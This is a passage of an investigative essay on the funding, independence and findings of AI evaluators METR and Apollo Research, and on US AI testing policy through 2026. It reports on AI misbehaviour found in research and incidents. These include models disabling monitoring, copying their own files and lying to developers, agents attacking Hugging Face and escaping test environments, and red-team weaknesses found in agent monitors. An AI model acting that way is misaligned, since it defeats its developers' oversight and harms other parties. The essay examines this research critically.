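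His best argument uses METR's own test. METR's conflict-of-interest policy tells staff to write down every potential conflict and then ask whether a "reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published them all. This is a good test, but METR's staff apply it themselves, to their own colleagues. The disclosures METR does publish are general. When it reports that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, it does not say which staff, which company, or what those people did on the assessment. These details matter because a close friend of an Anthropic manager raises more concern if they wrote the conclusions than if they checked the grammar.

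Naming friends and partners in public would intrude on people's private lives, which is a reason for METR's vagueness. Gyges urged METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which could avoid this problem. The firm could see the names and report only whether anyone with a serious conflict had a decisive role. He thought METR would have trouble meeting an auditor's standard, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

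### Apollo's grants and clients

Apollo's early funding is much easier to trace. Apollo Research announced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 and said it would start hiring once it had closed its funding gap. That June, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for startup costs, to support research on detecting deceptive models and on AI governance, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* (2024) records another $2,178,700 in May 2024. The two grants total $3,714,180.

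Good Ventures lists the second grant among its own, which documents a link in the chain Bass described, from Moskovitz's foundation to Apollo. Both grants came before the couple's reported transfer of the Anthropic shares in early 2025, so the foundation did not pay for them with those shares. However, Moskovitz was already an investor in Anthropic, so the possible conflict existed. Apollo also had other donors, and outsiders cannot work out what share of its budget the $3.7 million covered without knowing its total income.

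Apollo Research argued in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and said that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay it market rates. It does not accept payment that depends on the result. Apart from these fees, it refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it.

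These rules stop a company from promising Apollo a bonus for a clean report, or making a generous donation alongside a modest contract. But a company can still decide whether to hire Apollo again, a pressure METR avoids by refusing fees. The rule on investments covers only the organisations Apollo evaluates and does not mention their shareholders, so a venture fund with a large holding in Anthropic or OpenAI could apparently invest in Apollo without breaking it. This became more important in January 2026, when Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares, unlike a charity's project. Apollo's investors, if it has any, are not publicly known.

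Apollo Research lists Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, as a director, and David Duvenaud, who once led a team at Anthropic, as an adviser. Kokotajlo has said that AI companies hold all the bargaining power over evaluators. As a director of an evaluator, he is better placed than most to know how such negotiations go, but he also has an interest in better terms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to his organisation, the AI Futures Project, so Tallinn's money is connected to Apollo's board as well as to METR's funding.

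### How far "funded by effective altruists" is accurate

The phrase "funded by effective altruists" is partly true of METR. The Audacious grant, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money and the 2026 commitments add up to about $88.8 million. Of that, $10.8 million (12%) came from the fund or, according to Gyges, from Coefficient Giving through RAND. Another $61 million has no known donor, so the movement's share could be anywhere from 12% to 81%. Even the lower figure depends on treating Tallinn, who pays for work on AI catastrophe, as an effective altruist. The calculation also leaves out donors whose amounts METR does not give. Longview and Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform with roots in the movement, would raise the share, while Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences would lower it.

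METR's largest gift whose source and amount are public came through the Audacious Project, which is not an effective altruist body, and METR does not list Coefficient Giving as a direct supporter. Critics who call METR a product of effective altruist money are therefore claiming more than anyone has documented. The evidence better supports the claim that the movement gave METR its first home and many of its staff, and still provides some of its money.

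The phrase fairly describes how Apollo started, since every grant to it with a published amount in the table came from Open Philanthropy, but it doesn't fit Apollo well now that it charges clients and can take investors. Someone worried about its independence in 2026 would learn more from a list of its clients and shareholders than from its 2023 and 2024 grants.

Open Philanthropy published the exact amounts of its grants to Apollo. METR lists its supporters but not how much each gave. If it published those amounts, the range from 12% to 81% would narrow to roughly one number.

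## Whether the evaluators' findings lean towards alarm

Calling the evaluators a lobby implies a prediction about what they will find. If donors who fear an AI catastrophe influence METR's work, METR would keep finding serious danger and accept weak evidence for it. If the donors' Anthropic shares influence its work, METR would be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. Bass expected both, but the predictions are separate, and METR has published enough to test each at least roughly.

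An alarming finding may reflect a real danger, so it is not a sign of bias on its own. Bias would be more likely if an evaluator demanded less evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, or if its mistakes all ran in the same direction.

### Findings that played down AI

In its first tests, in early 2023, METR found that GPT-4 and Claude could not replicate on their own, although they could complete or mostly complete many of the smaller tasks involved. In August 2025 it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, spreading by itself or sabotaging its developers.

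The least alarming result came from a 2025 trial in which METR randomly assigned whether experienced software developers could use AI tools on each task. The developers worked more slowly when they were allowed to use the tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. METR published this result even though anyone trying to frighten the public about AI that builds its own successors had good reason to bury it, as did anyone protecting Anthropic, which sells coding tools.

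The trial tested the tools of early 2025. By its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) had newer data on how AI was accelerating developers. Coding tools had improved a great deal in the meantime, and an evaluator that ignored the change would have been less accurate, even if a suspicious reader could see METR moving back towards the story its donors prefer.

METR's most famous result is a chart showing how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When METR published the chart in March 2025, that length was doubling about every seven months. People who fear AI have used the chart as evidence that disaster is close, but investors have used it too. Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, citing METR's measurements, wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks.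 Because the chart draws money into AI development, it is poorly suited to slowing that development down. It helps Anthropic, but it also helps every other company that sells AI agents.

### How METR has judged Anthropic and OpenAI

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and in at least four of the reviews it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. This is evidence against the first prediction, that METR always finds danger, but it could support the second, that METR is lenient towards Anthropic, so the reasons METR gave matter.

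The first review concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report with METR, which agreed with that assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published its reviews of both versions.

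The review of May 2026 is the most useful, because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all the work.

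METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company that had automated a field might keep quiet about it. If METR was lenient anywhere in the review, it was here, and the leniency favoured a reassuring conclusion. An evaluator trying to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to draw attention to the missing answer.

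METR's October 2026 review, on the risk from misaligned models, is weaker evidence. In thezvi's summary, METR questioned the company's method but agreed that the risk was low. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review, called it "relatively lightweight".

A fair comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI needs similar work at both companies, and METR has done one closely matched pair of exercises. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The OpenAI exercise that METR published in October also lasted three weeks, and its two testers reported a similar result. The comparison is rough because the exercises were seven months apart and OpenAI faced two attackers instead of one. Still, METR found weaknesses at Anthropic, where Bass's theory would suggest a clean report.

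METR also does not seem to have exaggerated OpenAI's worst accident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. That is bad, but much less frightening than an attempt to escape human control. Investigators looking for a scandal at Anthropic's main competitor could have dwelt on that possibility instead.

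### The finding that Anthropic has doubled its speed

METR published its most alarming conclusion on 5 November 2026. It concerned Anthropic's own warning line, the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe its models had reached the line. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that, by the time it reaches the line, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the work.)

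METR disagreed in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the line.

The evidence came from a longer investigation inside Anthropic, in which evaluators worked on the company's data for about eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews with staff. They measured progress with an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to the results thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was "around twice" the earlier pace, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure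 of 1.3 or 3.

METR then looked for the cause of the change and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. 80,000 Hours reports that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Several steps in this argument could exaggerate the change:

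- The index covers tasks that a computer can mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, reported METR's own warning that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. METR also warned that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.
- If METR chose October 2025 as the dividing date because the scores began to climb faster there, the comparison would overstate the change.
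- The scores include three unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. thezvi thought that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had kept its old pace.
- Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and helped to analyse it. Any slant in their figures could have passed into METR's, whoever funds METR.

METR also used staff surveys, although in May it had criticised Anthropic for leaning on one. Its use of them is a good test of whether it applies a lower standard to alarming conclusions. In November it wrote that the surveys were consistent with a doubling but "challenging to interpret", and it gave more weight to the test scores, which is compatible with its criticism in May. However, readers cannot fully check how much the surveys influenced METR's final judgement because, according to its *Independent Assessment of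 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

This finding fits Bass's theory better than anything else METR has published. It is frightening, it makes Anthropic look formidable, and it appeared in the same month as the company's first share sale. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

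But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, since it cast doubt on what the company had said in August about its safety threshold. It added little as publicity, because Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi also wrote that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If he is right, the evaluators changed their minds after seeing the data, rather than finding what they had set out to find. thezvi wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would let someone outside METR and Anthropic judge the redacted evidence.

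Some of the alarm came from people who retold METR's finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the doubling but not the range. The presenter for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, called the finding possibly "the scariest AI report I've ever seen", though she gave the range later. In this case the movement did amplify an evaluator's result, but METR's own wording was more cautious.

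### Whether models scheme

Critics of METR have mostly written about its funding and friendships. Scientists working for the British government raised a more technical objection to the field that applies more directly to Apollo Research.

In tests published in December 2024, Apollo gave models a goal and placed them in a simulated workplace, where they came across documents showing that their developers planned to replace them or had a different goal. Models from several companies, including Anthropic, sometimes tried to switch off the monitoring, copied what they believed to be their own files to another server, or lied about what they had done. Researchers call this "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing one's own goal. In many of the runs, Apollo had told the models to achieve their goal at all costs.

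In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The best-known subject, a chimpanzee called Nim, learned many signs, but his trainer, Herbert Terrace, later studied the films and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers to get rewards. The twelve scientists, all at what is now the AI Security Institute, thought the ape researchers had attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They warned that researchers on scheming risked the same mistakes.

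Apollo's tests show why the warning matters. Suppose a model that has been ordered to reach its goal at all costs disables a monitor that stands in its way. One observer may see a plot against the developers, and another may see a machine following a badly worded order. Newspapers are likely to print a single striking transcript, but it can't show which reading is right. To find out, researchers would have to run the same scenario without the order and count how often the model still disables the monitor.

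This account of bias is more plausible than Bass's because it doesn't depend on a corrupt donor. Researchers who joined the field because they feared deceptive machines may be too quick to see deception, and their colleagues, who share the fear, may not object. Summerfield and colleagues criticised the research but also recommended ways to make it more rigorous, and their institute helps fund METR, so the field evidently contains people willing to criticise it.

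Apollo can reasonably argue that a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it will disable a monitor, even if nobody can say what the model "wants". The Hugging Face attack also weakens any complaint that such behaviour appears only in staged scenarios, because the agents broke into another company's real systems without anyone telling them to. On the other hand, the investigators' explanation, that the agents were trying to work out how a test was scored, is close to Terrace's conclusion about Nim, since both explain the behaviour as an attempt to get a reward and neither requires a plot.

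The same caution applies to METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without humans knowing about it. The claim about ability can be tested fairly easily by giving agents the necessary tasks, but "motive" is the kind of word Summerfield and colleagues warned about. METR hedged the claim with "plausibly" and "minimal", and applied it to the AI companies generally, including Anthropic.

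### The choice of what to study

An evaluator that studies only one kind of danger can give the public a slanted picture even if it reports every result honestly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described three lines of work for that autumn, on risk assessment, the abilities of AI systems and the monitoring of their behaviour. The first two explicitly concerned the loss of human control over AI. METR's list of updates from 2023 to November 2026 contains no study of discriminatory algorithms, surveillance or job losses, the kinds of harm that Politico's sources accused effective altruists of neglecting.

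METR can reply that it specialises, as SecureBio does in biology, and that it is open about this, since its name includes the words "threat research". This is a good answer for a research group, but a weaker one for an organisation that Amodei has held up as a model for inspectors across the industry, because a company could pass METR's inspection and still do serious harm of a kind METR does not examine.

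The choice of companies also matters. METR has published five reviews covering four of Anthropic's risk reports, whereas Google and Meta appear mainly in the joint report. The difference could reflect the friendships described earlier, or simply that Anthropic writes such reports and lets outsiders read them. Either way, the public learns more about Anthropic, good and bad, than about companies that share less with METR.

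Government institutes could test for some of these biases. If UK AISI or CAISI gave the same models the same tasks and got much lower scores, METR's measurements would look exaggerated. Neither institute could check the November estimate this way without access to Anthropic's unreleased models and internal records. Matching scores would not show whether METR was studying the right dangers. Summerfield and colleagues worked for a government and still wrote about scheming, so public funding alone does not guarantee different research questions.

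## What happened to the evaluators' standing in Washington

METR and Apollo Research never had much in Washington that an unfriendly administration could take away. Neither is known to hold a US federal contract. Their standing consisted of membership in a consortium, invitations from Congress, and good relations with the government's testing office, the AI Safety Institute at NIST. That office has since changed its name twice and lost three directors. Officials explained only some of these changes and rarely cited effective altruism as a reason.

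### The House letter and the consortium

On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the new institute. Three were Republicans and three were Democrats, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). They criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for planning research grants without announcing a competition. Federal science agencies normally invite applications and ask experts to review them, so that officials can't simply pay people they know. The lawmakers also doubted the research, warning that outside AI safety groups routinely "hide behind secrecy".

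Politico's report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, identified RAND as the planned research partner and described it as tied to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. Politico introduced the link to effective altruism, while the committee's lawmakers gave the handling of public money and the quality of the science as their reasons for the warning.

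The complaint about secrecy also applied to evaluators, because METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements. But the lawmakers wanted NIST to hold a competition, which METR could have entered as well as RAND. Jay Obernolte, one of the six who signed the letter, later supported outside verification by co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act.

Two months after the letter, NIST launched its AI Safety Institute Consortium, and both evaluators joined. In statements published by NIST, Beth Barnes of METR wrote that she was excited to help advance the science of evaluation, and Apollo looked forward to "a robust field of AI evaluations". The consortium had more than 200 members, including BP, the Cleveland Clinic, the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and a company that provides mental health care to children. The dispute over RAND had evidently not made the evaluators unwelcome,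 but membership in such a broad group did not show that NIST particularly favoured them.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Christiano had founded METR's parent organisation, and this is the most direct objection to effective altruism reported from inside the federal government in connection with someone so close to METR.

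VentureBeat's report relied on "at least two" anonymous people with direct knowledge. It did not name the staff who had threatened to leave or say how many there were. VentureBeat had not yet heard from Christiano, from the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, or from the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, who was said to be behind the choice. The sources could have been right about their colleagues' anger without knowing how many would leave.

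One of the sources also alleged that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, replied on X that quick hiring was worth celebrating, because President Biden's executive order had set tight deadlines. He told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the work the order required, such as assessing whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

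Kaushik also suggested a reason for the scientists' unease that had little to do with effective altruism. NIST is known for careful measurement of things that exist, such as the strength of a material or the accuracy of a clock, but the new institute was going to test for hypothetical risks. Scientists could have worried that this would damage NIST's reputation.

Despite the objections, Raimondo appointed Christiano in April as the institute's head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of the most advanced models. The government now employed an experienced advocate of METR's methods, although there is no evidence that he steered any work or money to METR.

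### The institute loses the word "safety"

The institute's position weakened soon after Donald Trump returned to office. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* reported that in February 2025 the institute sent nobody to the international AI summit in Paris, which Vice President JD Vance attended, and that Kelly announced she was stepping down. News organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss recently hired staff, which especially threatened the institute because it was little more than a year old.

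The planned dismissals were part of a drive to shrink the federal workforce, and nobody is reported to have cited effective altruism as a reason for them. Fortune (2025) wrote that gutting the institute would fit Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies but would be harder to reconcile with the views of his new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI.

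In March NIST changed the terms for outsiders working with the institute. Wired obtained the new agreement, and EMEA Tribune reprinted Wired's article as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partners. It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content came from, and asked partners to give priority to "reducing ideological bias".

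Under the reported changes, groups that worked on fairness or on detecting fake images lost tasks that NIST had previously asked for by name. METR could still test whether a model could escape human control, but NIST no longer listed the field that work belongs to. "Ideological bias" probably referred to a political slant in the models' answers, which Vance had also warned about in Paris, rather than to the beliefs of the people testing the models.

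Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. He said that national security had for too long been a cover for censorship and regulation, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He criticized the Biden administration's approach to regulation and did not mention effective altruism or its donors.

The Commerce Department still told the renamed centre to make voluntary agreements with private AI developers and evaluators, and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. SecureBio's biology tests fit that description easily. METR's work fit it less well, because much of it concerned models escaping human control, a danger that many officials regarded as speculative in 2025. Apollo's research on scheming had the same problem.

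In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI more to do. The centre was to test advanced American models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that built them, and to examine Chinese models for censorship, security flaws and agreement with Communist Party positions. The plan also called for a stronger "evaluations ecosystem". Although the administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name, the plan kept some safety work. It assigned CAISI to help DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, with a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, which is close to what METR and Apollo study.

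The centre did a lot of testing under its new name. By the spring of 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. Its agreements were with the developers, and Lutnick had made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

### Two directors in 2026

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and had left by Thursday. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), cited anonymous sources in reporting that the White House had forced him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the Post also reported that the White House acted after realising where he had worked, although his LinkedIn profile showed that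 he had been at Anthropic since December 2024.

The Commerce Department gave a blander account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to Mitchell's sources, the department chose his replacement while he was still completing the formalities of joining. The two accounts disagree about who made the decision but do not conflict on the reason, because the department gave none.

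The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company after it refused to loosen its safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Three days before Burns started, the Washington Examiner reported that staff whom Jason Matheny brought into the Biden White House had pushed for policies Anthropic supported and had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in the company. The Examiner article repeated part of the older case against effective altruists in government, but the Post's sources talked about Burns's employer, not the movement or its money.

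Burns had not come from METR or Apollo, but his removal matters to them because METR also hires from Anthropic. If a past job at Anthropic disqualifies someone from running CAISI, it could also keep some of METR's staff out of CAISI, the government office whose work is most similar to METR's. Commerce had appointed Christiano in 2024 despite an objection to his philosophy, but in 2026 Burns's past employer was reportedly enough to get him removed.

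His replacement, Chris Fall, had a more conventional government career. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. Fall resigned after three months in the new job. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 20 July, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration had not disclosed why he left. Arvind Raman, the official who oversees NIST, took over temporarily.

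CAISI was also losing influence over policy. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, at a time when AI models had become good at finding them. The Commerce Department took part, but NDTV noted that CAISI was not named among the participants, although one of its main tasks was assessing cybersecurity risks. The White House gave no public reason for leaving it out. The omission counts against attributing the centre's decline to its links with effective altruists, because by July its first director had left, the administration had rewritten its mission, and an official from Trump's first term had been running it.

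The centre later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that politicians might alter or suppress its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

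The federal office responsible for testing AI has $10 million a year to spend, about the same as the "up to" $10 million that Congress was preparing to give the original institute in March 2024. Donations to METR passed that sum in 2024, before the much larger commitments of 2026. Critics accuse METR of having too much influence over AI policy. It now has more money than the federal office, but it has no official powers and can only test what companies let it see.

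### The White House and outside evaluators

The administration became openly hostile to effective altruism in September 2026, when the Defense Department posted its slogan against the movement. The department took no known action against METR or Apollo at the same time. Curi reported that week that the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. An official told her that the companies had the most expertise and, if they were so worried, had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

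Curi wrote that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading AI companies. She did not attribute the complaint about METR's effective altruist ties to the White House. The objection to company ties could also apply to evaluators with no connection to effective altruism, including Accenture.

Curi gave two examples of such ties, and one is more serious than anything on the New York Post's list. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, the company under investigation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. By that account, he was not on the board during the investigation, but OpenAI could already have been considering him. The date when those discussions began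 isn't public. The other example was an Anthropic employee who had recently left to work at METR.

People proposed several alternatives to the existing evaluators. Booz Allen already tested AI systems for its clients, and its head of AI criticised many existing evaluations for measuring only performance. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models, and a former Trump adviser called for the veteran programmer John Carmack to get involved. The administration adopted none of these ideas as policy.

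### The accord of 29 September

Instead, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covered the companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic describes the pledge on outside auditing as a promise to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", wording that covers a nonprofit such as METR as well as an accounting or consulting firm.

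The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, but it was still unclear whether CAISSI would have any part in checking that the companies kept their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the companies were setting up their own evaluations and hiring outsiders.

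Through the accord, the administration accepted the kind of work METR and Apollo do without endorsing either of them. The accord lets companies choose their evaluators. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but regulators choose those supervisors and banks cannot dismiss them. METR could therefore flourish under the accord despite the administration's distrust, as long as Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to work with it.

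UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access on 15 October, and that it placed METR alone at the highest of three levels of outside assessment. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI also tied its November agreements with METR, Apollo and two other assessors to the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described OpenAI as acting under political pressure after its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

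The accord does not deserve all the credit for this work, because Amodei and Altman had both promised embedded evaluators 17 days before the signing. thezvi pointed out that OpenAI's November announcement cited the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge, which was much stronger because it promised access like an employee's. He thought it plausible that the four agreements satisfied the accord. If he is right, the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge had.

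### The remaining ties with the federal testing office

The consortium is the only documented formal tie between the evaluators and the federal testing office, and it may have lapsed. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a broader focus on AI innovation and adoption, and invited new members. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. There is no public confirmation that METR or Apollo signed, and METR's website still uses the consortium's old name.

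If they did, the new consortium would have some work for them. One of its six task groups deals with methods of evaluating and measuring AI, and another with chemical and biological security. NIST selects new members with relevant technical skills in the order it receives their complete applications. So METR's membership status would not prove that officials favour it or have thrown it out.

Direct agreements with CAISI, the government's testing office, would be better evidence of the evaluators' standing. CAISI has agreements to test AI developers' models before release, and it also has an agreement with at least one commercial evaluator, Scale AI. Scale announced its partnership in February 2025, weeks after Trump took office. The two have since produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions designed to measure how far a model could help a novice do something harmful. FedScoop's *Scale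 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models on it and found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it.

The testing office has no known comparable agreement with METR or Apollo. A simple preference for evaluators without ties to AI companies does not seem to explain this difference, because the government kept working with Scale after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. METR's links to Anthropic, through donors and friends, are much weaker than Meta's stake in Scale. However, Scale offered a test for chemical risks, which Lutnick had asked for in his instructions, while METR's best-known work is on other subjects.

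Some Republicans in Congress wanted the testing office, CAISI, to build on the work of outside groups. In June 2026 the office of Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, released a letter about CAISI that praised the country's "healthy and competitive ecosystem of AI researchers and benchmarking organizations" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The letter said that publishing such groups' findings benefits future researchers, and it placed CAISI at the centre of federal efforts in the field. The praise was general, and it came in the same year that the administration removed one CAISI director and lost another.

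### Whether Congress investigated METR

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Andy Kim was its senior Democrat. In his written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had been observed to do, and discussed the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents across the industry.

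Painter leads METR's work with governments and was once a fellow at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to METR's *Chris Painter*. He testified as an expert two weeks after Bass called on Congress to investigate a network that Bass said included METR. A Republican led the Senate subcommittee that invited Painter, so the campaign in the conservative press had not made METR unacceptable to every Republican. The invitation is weak evidence of the White House's view of METR, because the White House does not control whom a Senate subcommittee invites.

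There is no public sign that Congress has ever opened an inquiry into METR. Congress has directed its demands to the AI companies. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats called for hearings and signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The closest Congress came to an inquiry into effective altruist funding was Senator Cruz's letter to RAND in September 2024. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz cited Open Philanthropy's grants and described a RAND scientist who had sat on OpenAI's board as an "effective altruism advocate". He also noted that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute. But his main accusation was that RAND had helped the Biden administration to censor Americans, and he asked for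 information about RAND's work on the executive order and on disinformation.

Cruz wrote that letter as the committee's senior minority member, so he could only ask for RAND's cooperation. By September 2025 he was chairman, according to the hearing record *AI’ve Got a Plan* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). As chairman he had much more power to pursue the evaluators and their funders, but he is not known to have used it against METR or Apollo.

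METR could still become a witness in a federal investigation. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, citing Axios, reported that the commission would later send subpoenas to third-party organisations, which nobody has named. METR studied incidents at both companies, so it would be an obvious source of evidence, but a subpoena for its records would not mean that the commission suspected it of anything.

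Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control of committees and their subpoenas on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The latest proposals in its list of technology investigations, from late November, concern Google, the chipmaker Nvidia, and companies that supply the Department of Homeland Security. An inquiry like the one Bass proposed would probably need Democratic support, but he aimed his case largely at conservatives.

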